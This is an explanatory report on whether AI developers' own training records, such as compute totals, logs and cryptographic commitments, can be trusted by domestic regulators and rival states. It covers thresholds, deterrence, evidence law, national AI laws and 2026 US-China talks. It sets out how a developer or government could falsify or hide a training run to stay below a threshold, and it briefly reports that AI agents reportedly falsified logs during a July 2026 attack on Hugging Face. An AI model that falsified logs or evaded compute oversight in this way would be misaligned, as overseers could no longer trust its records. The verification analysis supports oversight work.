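# Developers' own AI training records as evidence before domestic regulators and between rival states

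## What a training record contains and who is asked to believe it

AI developers keep detailed files on how they train their models. During training, a computer system repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, often hundreds of billions of them) until the model predicts its training data well. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Engineers need the files to restart a run after a hardware failure, trace faults and account for the cost. Together, the files that document how a developer made a model (the data, code, chips, amount of computation, intermediate copies and dates) form its *provenance record*.

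Governments care about these files because computation is one of the few things about an AI model that a rule can express as a number. The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A *compute threshold* is a total above which a run falls under a rule. A domestic rule might require the developer to test the model, while a treaty might forbid such runs or allow them only on agreed conditions. Either way, somebody has to establish how big a run was, and the developer knows this best. A developer's statement that its own provenance record is true is a *self-attestation*, whether or not it is signed.

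The *host state* is the state where the developer works and whose law applies to it. Its regulator must decide whether to believe the developer's training record, but it deals with the developer directly and can rely on legal reporting duties. The *verifying state* is the treaty partner that must make the same decision, and it may never deal with the developer at all. It receives a *declaration*, a record or summary that the host state formally gives to its treaty partners. Both the developer and the host government have therefore handled any figure in a declaration, and either could have changed it.

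### What the files hold

Formats differ between developers, but the record of a large training run usually contains the same kinds of information. A data manifest lists the files used in training, where each came from and how the developer filtered them. The code archive holds the exact version of the training program and its settings, such as how many examples the model processes at each step, how fast the parameters change and which random numbers the program used to shuffle the data. A hardware inventory gives the type, number and location of the chips, sometimes with serial numbers. Logs show when the chips were running and how the model's error fell over time. The program also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model made at regular intervals during training, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work.

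Developers designed their training records for their own engineers. The time stamps come from the developer's own clocks, the performance figures come from its own monitoring software, and the staff who keep the logs can usually edit them. Such records are fine for debugging but a poor starting point for persuading a suspicious foreign government.

### A declared run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Imagine that two states have agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that a developer in one of them declares a run of 8 × 10^24. The figure rests on four numbers from its record:

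10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 2,000,000 seconds = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The 10^15 is each chip's peak speed, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 when working with 16-bit numbers. The 0.40 is utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mostly to waiting for data from memory or from one another. Two million seconds is a little over 23 days.

The run is close to the threshold. With the other figures unchanged, it would have reached 10^25 at 50 per cent utilisation, with 12,500 chips instead of 10,000, or by running for 29 days instead of 23. A developer that wanted to hide a run at the threshold would only have to understate one of these figures by a fifth, or all three by about 7 per cent each.

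The total can also be calculated from the model's size and the amount of training data, without any figures about the chips. For the usual design of language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. If the developer's model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 13.3 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^11 × 1.33 × 10^13, which is again about 8 × 10^24 operations. This agreement is mildly reassuring, since an honest mistake in one calculation would usually make the totals differ. It is only weak evidence against deliberate forgery, because a forger can do the same arithmetic and adjust the token count to fit.

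### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Hash functions are the start of a good technical answer to some of the worry about edited files. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same hash, but changing one digit in a terabyte of logs produces a hash that looks unrelated to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash (brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer), so the hash can serve as the file's fingerprint.

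To make a *commitment*, the developer hashes its log on the day the run ends and gives the verifying state only the hash, which does not reveal the log's contents. If a question comes up a year later, the developer produces the log, and the verifying state hashes it and compares the two hashes. A match shows that the log has not changed since the hand-over. Changing even a 50 to a 40 would produce a different hash. The developer must hand over the hash early, because a hash that it keeps to itself and produces alongside the log is no evidence of when it wrote the log.

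If a file is short, such as one containing only a FLOP total, a rival could hash every plausible version until one matched, so the developer adds a long secret random number to the file before hashing it and reveals that number later. The developer can also cover many files with a single commitment. It hashes each of, say, a million files, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one string remains. To open one file later, it reveals that file and about twenty intermediate hashes, and the other 999,999 files stay private. This helps when the files are trade secrets or very large. A checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while its hash takes up 32 bytes.

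A *digital signature* is evidence of who approved the file. The developer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. A signing program combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then run the file, the signature and the public key through a checking program, which accepts only if somebody with the private key signed exactly that file. The verifying state still has to check that the public key belongs to the developer, and it cannot tell from the signature whether the developer signed willingly, signed on its government's orders or had its key stolen.

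A signature shows who approved a file, and a commitment shows that the file has not changed since, but neither shows that its contents are true. Suppose a training run used 60 per cent of the chips' peak and so took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. Before anyone computes a hash, an engineer changes the 60 in the log to 40, and the developer then signs the false log and commits to it. Years later the signature is still valid and the hash still matches, because the developer approved the false log and has kept it unchanged.

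Commitments make a lie harder to maintain. If developers must hand over a hash of every checkpoint during the run, a dishonest developer has to settle on its false version before it knows what anyone will ask, and it cannot change that version afterwards. This helps only if someone later asks a question that would expose a false record.

### Authentic, accurate, complete

A developer that puts a record forward is usually making three claims at once, and they come apart easily.

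The record is *authentic* if it comes from the party named on it and nobody has altered it since. Signatures and early commitments can establish this almost entirely, provided nobody has stolen the keys.

A training record is *accurate* if the events it describes happened. In the example, this would mean that 10,000 chips ran for two million seconds at 40 per cent utilisation, using the code and data in the files. Showing this takes evidence from outside the record, which might come from the building, from rerunning parts of the training, or from the chips, as in remote attestation, where a chip signs a statement about what software it is running.

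A training record is *complete* if the developer left out nothing that it should have declared. Every line in the record of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP run could be true, but the record would be incomplete if the developer copied the last checkpoint to a second data centre and trained it there for another 4 × 10^24 FLOP without telling anyone. The finished model would then have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifying state could not find the extra training by studying the record, because the evidence is on chips that the record doesn't cover. It would miss an entirely separate secret model for the same reason.

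Whether a record is complete also depends partly on how the treaty is drafted. The parties have to agree whether the total includes abandoned runs, later fine-tuning, and the computation an older model uses to write training data for a new one. If the treaty is vague, a developer could omit all of these in good faith. A state that fears a rival's hidden project will probably care more about completeness than about anything else in the record, but cryptography helps least with that claim.

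### What the United States and China have agreed

The threshold in the example is invented. The United States and China have agreed to much less on AI, with no verification.

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it (聯合新聞網, United Daily News, Taiwan, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that same week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

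The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes it next to the Chinese State Council's version. The two versions differ in vocabulary, since the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI", and slightly in timing. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it in November, the month also given in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The passages on AI don't mention declaring training runs, handing over records or checking the other side's statements.

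On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and he described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Exchanging testing practices could in time give both sides a common vocabulary for records. An alert, though, would be one government's claim about models under its own jurisdiction, and neither has announced any way for the other to check it.

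Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

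The politics around the talks do not favour anything more intrusive for now. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne.

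聯合新聞網 reported that the November exchange was due on the 27th and that preparations were part of the same trade consultation process as the September round. It remains unconfirmed whether the session took place or what came of it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

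## Why a domestic regulator can act on a developer's own record

A domestic regulator can often act on a developer's training record before checking it, much as a tax office does with a tax return. The office accepts most returns as filed, audits a small share and fines the taxpayers it catches lying. This works because taxpayers know when they file that the office can later use its legal powers to investigate.

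An AI regulator can have the same kind of backing. It can demand the logs behind a summary or test the finished model, and a court can fine the developer for a false statement. Some laws provide for outside auditors or protect employees who report their employer. Former staff and competitors may also talk. This backing gives the regulator much more reason to believe the document the developer files.

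### When a false record pays

Suppose that a developer cares only about money. It will file a false record if

G > p × F

where G is what the lie is worth, p is the chance that somebody exposes it, and F is what the developer then loses. The economist Gary Becker developed this way of thinking about offences in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion gains €60 million by understating the size of a training run and so avoiding a month of safety tests. If exposure would cost it €600 million, lying pays only when the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent, but if exposure would cost it €1 million, lying pays even when exposure is certain. The first figure is the most the EU could fine a company of this size, and the second is close to California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

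The fine is only part of F, because a developer caught lying may also lose customers, investors and government contracts. Employees have different incentives from the company, since an engineer who edits a log gains little of the €60 million but may lose a career over it.

Several weak checks can together raise p, the chance that a false figure is exposed. Suppose an auditor would notice it 20 per cent of the time, an employee would report it 20 per cent of the time, and a customer or competitor would report it 10 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, p is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 42 per cent. The actual chance is probably lower, because a team small and careful enough to fool the auditor can probably also hide the lie from its colleagues.

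### How far a clean record should lower suspicion

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a clean record should change a regulator's mind about whether the developer broke the rule. Here it is the probability of seeing a record that shows no breach if the developer broke the rule, divided by the probability of seeing such a record if the developer did not.

Suppose that, before reading a developer's record, the regulator puts the chance of a breach at 10 per cent. It also believes that violators file a clean record 20 per cent of the time and that compliant developers always do. Of 1,000 such developers, it would expect 100 to have broken the rule and 20 of those to file clean records, along with all 900 compliant developers. A clean record therefore lowers the probability of a breach from 10 per cent to 20 in 920, or about 2 per cent.

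At 2 per cent, the regulator can reasonably leave the developer alone for now and send its few inspectors to companies whose filings have gaps. It can reopen the case if new evidence emerges.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that only 20 per cent of violators file clean records, and that assumption depends on the deterrence condition. In this example the other 80 per cent admit the breach, miss the deadline or hand in something visibly incomplete, because they fear the consequences of a lie more than those of the breach. If penalties were so light that 80 per cent of violators filed clean records, the result would be 80 in 980, or about 8 per cent, and the regulator would hardly have changed its initial estimate. A foreign government doing this calculation has to use its own figure for the share of violators who file clean records, which is usually much higher.

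The 20 remaining violators are also unlikely to be typical, because they are the ones who thought they could avoid being caught. A regulator that audits only suspicious-looking records will tend to miss the best liars, so it also has to audit some records at random.

### Routine logs and statements made for a dispute

US courts had rules for admitting a company's own records as evidence long before language models existed. The rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, but Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must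 testify to these conditions or certify them. The opposing party can still keep the record out by showing that its source or how it was made makes it untrustworthy.

The reasoning is that a company relies on its payroll and invoices, so it has its own motive to get them right, and that clerks who record hundreds of routine events seldom know which one will end up in court.

*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) marks the limit of the exception. After an accident at a railway crossing in Massachusetts, the train's driver gave a statement to a railway manager and a representative of the state's utilities commission. He died before the trial, and the railway tried to use the statement in its defence. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude it, even though a public official had been present at the interview. The justices reasoned that even if railways take such statements after every accident,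 the statements are useful mainly in litigation and hardly at all in running trains.

A training run produces documents of both kinds. The logs that record every minute how hard the chips are working are something like a payroll, since the engineers depend on them. A two-page summary that the legal department writes for a regulator is closer to the train driver's statement. Regulators therefore have reason to ask for the logs themselves, preferably in copies that date from the run. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a qualified person to authenticate such a copy by certifying that its hash matches the original's.

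The analogy between training logs and ordinary business records has limits. Rule 803(6), the business-records exception to hearsay, governs only whether a court may consider a record, and a judge or jury can still disbelieve it. A log also becomes less routine once it has legal consequences. If engineers know that the utilisation figure determines whether their run crosses a compute threshold, they have a reason to distort it that they lacked when they used it only to find broken chips. However, under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent uses it, so a regulator could put a developer's incriminating log before a court without relying on the business-records exception.

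### What the laws require

The five sets of rules that matter most here differ in what a developer must report about its training, and they differ even more in what happens if the report is false.

| Rules | Compute threshold | Training compute in the required documents? | Main outside check | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Commission can demand documents and test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
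| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | No | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | No | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| China, generative AI and algorithm rules | None | No | Officials can inspect and demand explanations | 100,000 yuan for a false algorithm filing; suspension of the service is possible |

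The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a provenance record. The European Commission explains that the act applies to any provider that sells general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold used in the earlier invented example, poses "systemic risk", and it imposes heavier duties on the provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate a model it learns about in another way, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

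Providers must also keep technical documentation that includes the computation used in training, the training time and a description of the data. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission demand this documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance, which would presumably include the raw logs. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary.

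Testing a model doesn't show precisely how many operations its training took. But anyone with the model's files can count its parameters, and if the data records included the number of tokens, the Commission could estimate the total from those two numbers.

The fines apply to the record as well as to the underlying conduct. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. This covers a record that is true but partial, which would otherwise be the easiest kind to defend, and the Commission doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie. Refusing access to a model carries the same maximum fine. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine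 afterwards.

Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider to the European Commission, through a channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, when it suspects a systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

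California's law covers less of the training record. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other modifications. The developer must publish a report with each new model, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A "large" developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and publish the safety framework it follows. None of these documents has to state how much computation the developer used.

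The threshold still matters because it determines which developers have to report, and each developer initially applies it to itself. A developer that understated its total by enough would appear to have no duty to report. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this problem. It instructed the state's Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year from 2027, to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

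SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A false FLOP total is not obviously either kind of statement, though it could become part of a case if the developer used it to explain why it had published nothing. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists that exemption among several late concessions, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

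The protection for employees is stronger than the fines. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. However, the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training logs might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

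New York's RAISE Act follows the same template from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, with a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day that false information in it goes uncorrected. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, but not training runs. The version described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) would have added a yearly independent audit and given the Attorney General access to unredacted safety documents, but the final text includes neither. New York instead has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting duties, so it could ask for compute totals later without a new law.

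Illinois kept a requirement that developers undergo an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this as the one feature that neither California nor New York has, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The details here come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. It can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The lead auditor signs the report, which must assess the developer's internal controls.

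The auditor judges whether the developer complied with the act's transparency and framework duties. It need not recalculate the size of a training run, but a competent auditor who found the company's compute accounting in disorder would have reason to mention it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, and scandals such as Enron's show that this arrangement can fail. The Illinois version is untested because the first audits are not due until 2028.

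Competitors have little role in enforcing the American acts. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California leaves civil penalties to its Attorney General but allows employees to sue over retaliation. Competitors and former staff can still take what they know to the authorities or the press. Current and former OpenAI employees did something similar in June 2024 with an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted while considering an earlier safety bill. Such people may find it harder to speak when their own government wants them silent.

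China's rules centre on filing and self-assessment. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms govern the filing, which includes a self-assessment report. A 2024 technical standard sets out what the provider should test. For instance, the provider must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass.

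Officials may inspect the provider, which must then explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. They can revoke an algorithm filing that a provider obtained with false material and, in serious cases, fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine is tiny for a large company, so the main deterrent is the threat of losing permission to operate. The Interim Measures focus on content and data, though, and set no compute threshold. They also don't cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China.

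### How well the backing holds up

The main practical doubt is whether regulators can use these powers. To check a compute total, a regulator has to read logs from thousands of chips and know what normal utilisation looks like, and most people with that skill work for developers. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which spends most of its time on wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Illinois also relies on its emergency management agency. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new office, but that doesn't guarantee it can recruit engineers. If developers come to believe that nobody reads the filings, p falls, more violators file clean records, and the regulator's 2 per cent is no longer justified.

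The United States also has no equivalent duty at the federal level. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, as Alston & Bird summarise it, directs federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI. It can still be a crime for a company to knowingly lie to a federal agency on a material point, but nothing requires the company to hand over a training record. California's act gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

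The White House accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't fill the gap. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which could lose it money, but no court could fine it for the breach. An auditor's report under the accord might still be useful evidence if the auditor were independent and saw the raw files.

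Penalties for false statements may also make developers say less. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk if any statement might later count as misleading. This seems plausible for interviews and blog posts. It applies less to required documents, because omitting them is itself a violation and the good-faith exemption protects developers that make honest mistakes.

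Penalties can't deter a developer from submitting a false record if it doesn't know the record is false. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) reportedly falsified logs. A developer that relied on such logs could unknowingly sign a false record. The EU can fine the developer for negligence, which gives it a reason to protect its logs from its own systems, but California's good-faith exemption might spare it a penalty. Either regulator would need other evidence to check the logs against, such as electricity bills or the records of the company that rented out the chips.

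Defenders of domestic reporting can fairly reply that a regulator can influence what developers file without checking much, or soon. A developer has to decide what to write before it knows whether anyone will open the logs, and a false filing has to go undetected for years while employees who could expose it leave or fall out with their managers. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent a year, it reaches 41 per cent over five years. A regulator short of experts can also hire some for one important case, as a warning to other companies.

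The reply is strongest where the penalty grows with the size of the company. For the developer with a €20 billion turnover, a 41 per cent chance of the EU's maximum fine is an expected loss of about €246 million, four times what the lie was worth. In California, the same chance of a single maximum fine is an expected loss of $410,000. Repeated false statements could bring several fines, but most of the deterrent in California has to come from how customers, investors and staff would react if they learned of the lie.

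## Why the same record loses weight before a rival state

After reading a clean record, the domestic regulator in the earlier example could lower its estimate of the chance of a breach from 10 per cent to about 2. If the developer's government gives the same file to a rival state, that state has little reason to lower its own estimate, because most of the risks of lying to a domestic regulator do not apply to lying to a rival state.

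### What stops at the border

Neither the Chinese nor the US government can compel a company in the other's country to hand over its logs. Either can ask, but the host state can refuse by citing trade secrets or national security, which will only sometimes be the real reason.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that treaty partners could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define non-cooperation as a breach in its own right. Either rule would give the host state a reason to open its records, but the verifying state still couldn't collect them itself.

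The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, doesn't fill this gap because it can hear cases only between states that have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The judges may ask a government for documents, but they can't seize them. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about British warships that struck mines off Albania, Britain withheld its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to hold the refusal against Britain.

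The International Court of Justice had similar trouble in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), which Nicaragua brought over American support for the contra rebels and the mining of its ports. The United States contested jurisdiction, lost, and took no further part in the case. The Court could have appointed a body to investigate, but it thought this impractical, partly because the investigators might have had to enter the United States. One of Nicaragua's witnesses, an American who had worked for a government agency that did confidential work, kept his testimony within strict limits, evidently to avoid breaking American law.

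An AI engineer would take a greater legal risk by giving training logs to a rival state than to a domestic regulator. California protects some employees who report a violation to the state's Attorney General, but an engineer who took the same logs to Chinese officials could face prosecution under the US Economic Espionage Act. A Chinese engineer who approached US officials would risk a charge under China's state-secrets law. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification and outline ways to protect staff from state suppression. But they say it is unclear how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

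The host state may also have ordered the developer to falsify its records. The domestic case for believing a record depends on the government wanting the truth and punishing developers who hide it. Under a treaty, the same government may gain more from a false figure than the developer does, and its prosecutors and inspectors then work for a government that wants the false figure to be believed.

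### Who might be lying

Because both the developer and the host government handle a declaration, there are four possibilities.

| Case | Developer | Host government | Effect of the host state's own penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | Reports truthfully | Passes the record on | They encourage careful records |
| Rogue developer | Falsifies the record | Passes it on in good faith | They deter the lie |
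| Coerced developer | Keeps true records | Orders a false declaration | They may deter anyone from revealing the truth |
| Collusion | Falsifies the record | Helps or approves | None, or they protect the lie |

In the earlier example, an edited log showed 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.2 × 10^25. If a rogue developer edited the log without telling the ministry, the host state was deceived too and has every reason to follow up a tip from its treaty partner. But its diplomats' sincerity is weak evidence that the figure is correct, because an ambassador who honestly believes it may also have been deceived.

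Suppose a developer's engineers log the true total, and the ministry then orders the developer to declare a lower one. If the developer altered the logs to match, its early commitments would expose the change. They would not expose it if the order came before the run started and the logs were false from the first day. The government could also forbid the developer to open the logs at all, but that would look suspicious.

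If a developer and its government collude, they can prepare a consistent false training history while the engineers keep the real logs somewhere else. The rival state couldn't tell from the record alone whether it was honest.

### From 10 per cent to 9.8

Suppose that the verifying state starts with the domestic regulator's 10 per cent suspicion but believes that violators file clean records 98 per cent of the time. A government that secretly breaks a treaty will normally take care of the paperwork. Out of 1,000 such cases, the verifying state would expect 98 clean records from the 100 violators and 900 from everyone else:

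98 / (98 + 900) = 0.098

The rival state's suspicion falls from 10 per cent to about 9.8 per cent. More records of the same kind would add little. Ten clean declarations in a row would lower the figure to about 8.3 per cent if they were independent, but they wouldn't be, because a state that can forge one can probably forge ten.

The 98 per cent is really an assumption about who does the cheating. Let s be the share of violations that the host government orders or joins. If violators with government backing always file clean records, and rogue developers do so 20 per cent of the time, as in the domestic example, the overall share is

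s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

This comes to 98 per cent when s is 97.5 per cent. Two analysts could therefore agree about every line of a record and still disagree about its value, because one trusts the government that sent it less than the other does.

A record that shows a breach, by contrast, is strong evidence, because compliant states have almost no reason to confess to a violation they didn't commit. The exception is when someone has made an arithmetic mistake.

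### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it carries no penalty, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, while the receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. The sender sends a message and the receiver chooses a response. The receiver wants the response to match the number, but the sender wants it to differ from the number by a fixed amount, b. For AI, the number might stand for how much training a state has done, and the response for how hard its rival races to catch up. The state would then want its rival's response to be lower than the number by b.

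If b is zero, the sender can tell the truth. With any larger b, exact figures aren't credible, because the receiver knows the sender would shade them downwards, but rough statements can still be. If b is 0.1, the sender can credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.7. The receiver responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A sender whose number is exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Senders with smaller numbers do best by saying "below", and those with larger numbers by saying "above". The dividing line rises with b, and once b reaches 0.25 the line is at 1 and the messages convey nothing.

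A state's word alone gives a rival little evidence that it stayed below a compute threshold, because every state wants its rival to believe this whether or not it is true. Filings to a domestic regulator avoid this problem because penalties make a developer worse off for filing a false record than a true one.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon describes two ways a government can make its messages credible by accepting a loss or the risk of one. It can sink costs, for instance by paying to move troops before a crisis, or tie its hands, for instance by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Fearon was writing about threats to fight, but the idea applies to training records if providing them would hurt violators more than those who comply.

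Suppose a compliant state gains 10 units if its rival believes it, while a violator gains 15 because it would have both the treaty's benefits and its secret model. If preparing an elaborate record takes effort worth 5 units, both will prepare one, and the rival learns nothing from that effort. Now suppose admitting inspectors exposes secrets worth 5 units to either state, but a violator also has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and losing 40. The violator's expected loss is 25 units, more than the 15 it could gain, so only the compliant state would admit inspectors.

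An unverified claim can still have large effects on people who believe it. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for about $6 million. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts. Anyone could download the model and see that it was good, but the cost figure came from the company itself and left out earlier research and test runs. An American official would have needed other evidence to find out how much computation DeepSeek had really used.

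### How the International Court of Justice treats a state's own word

In the Nicaragua case, two Nicaraguan ministers testified in person and the US Secretary of State supplied an affidavit, and the two sides' sworn accounts contradicted each other. The judges reasoned that a minister whose country is in litigation over an armed conflict will probably avoid saying anything that hurts its cause. They kept the parts of such evidence that went against the minister's own side or that nobody disputed, and treated the rest "with great reserve". They also gave particular weight to senior officials' statements outside the courtroom that acknowledged unfavourable facts.

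The Court inferred a good deal from small admissions. When a reporter asked President Reagan about the CIA's role in an attack on a Nicaraguan oil depot, he refused to comment on specific operations but defended covert action in general. The Court read this as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, though not necessarily that American personnel had taken part directly. The United States had also given the Court a background paper with aerial photographs of Nicaraguan ports and camps, which the judges used as evidence that American planes had been flying over Nicaragua. A host state could likewise reveal too much by submitting a training record, such as a network log that shows more chips than it has declared.

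The International Court of Justice (2005) set out its approach more fully in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*, which concerned Ugandan military operations in the Congo. The Court said it would treat with caution any material that a party had specially prepared for the case, or that came from a single source. It preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge. The Congo had accused Ugandan troops of joining an airborne attack on the Kitona base, and had relied partly on the testimony of captured soldiers, which it never produced. The Court did not find the accusation proved.

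These standards favour raw logs over a declaration that a ministry writes for its treaty partners, much as the American business-records rule favours them over a summary written for a regulator. But the information in both the logs and the declaration comes from the same developer, so their agreement adds little evidence. The judges in the Nicaragua case had the same concern about press reports, since several reports drawn from one source are worth no more than that source.

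A rival state can copy the Court's approach only up to a point. When a claimant can't prove its accusation in court, it loses and the accused state is not held responsible, but a government that can't prove its rival is cheating may still decide to build a bigger model.

### Why the host state also has reason for doubt

The verifying state may misuse what it sees. Training settings and data sources would help a competitor, and a list of chip locations would help a military planner. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that under some agreements each state has to prove its own compliance and check the other's. Both then have something to lose from a leak, although the state with the better models has more.

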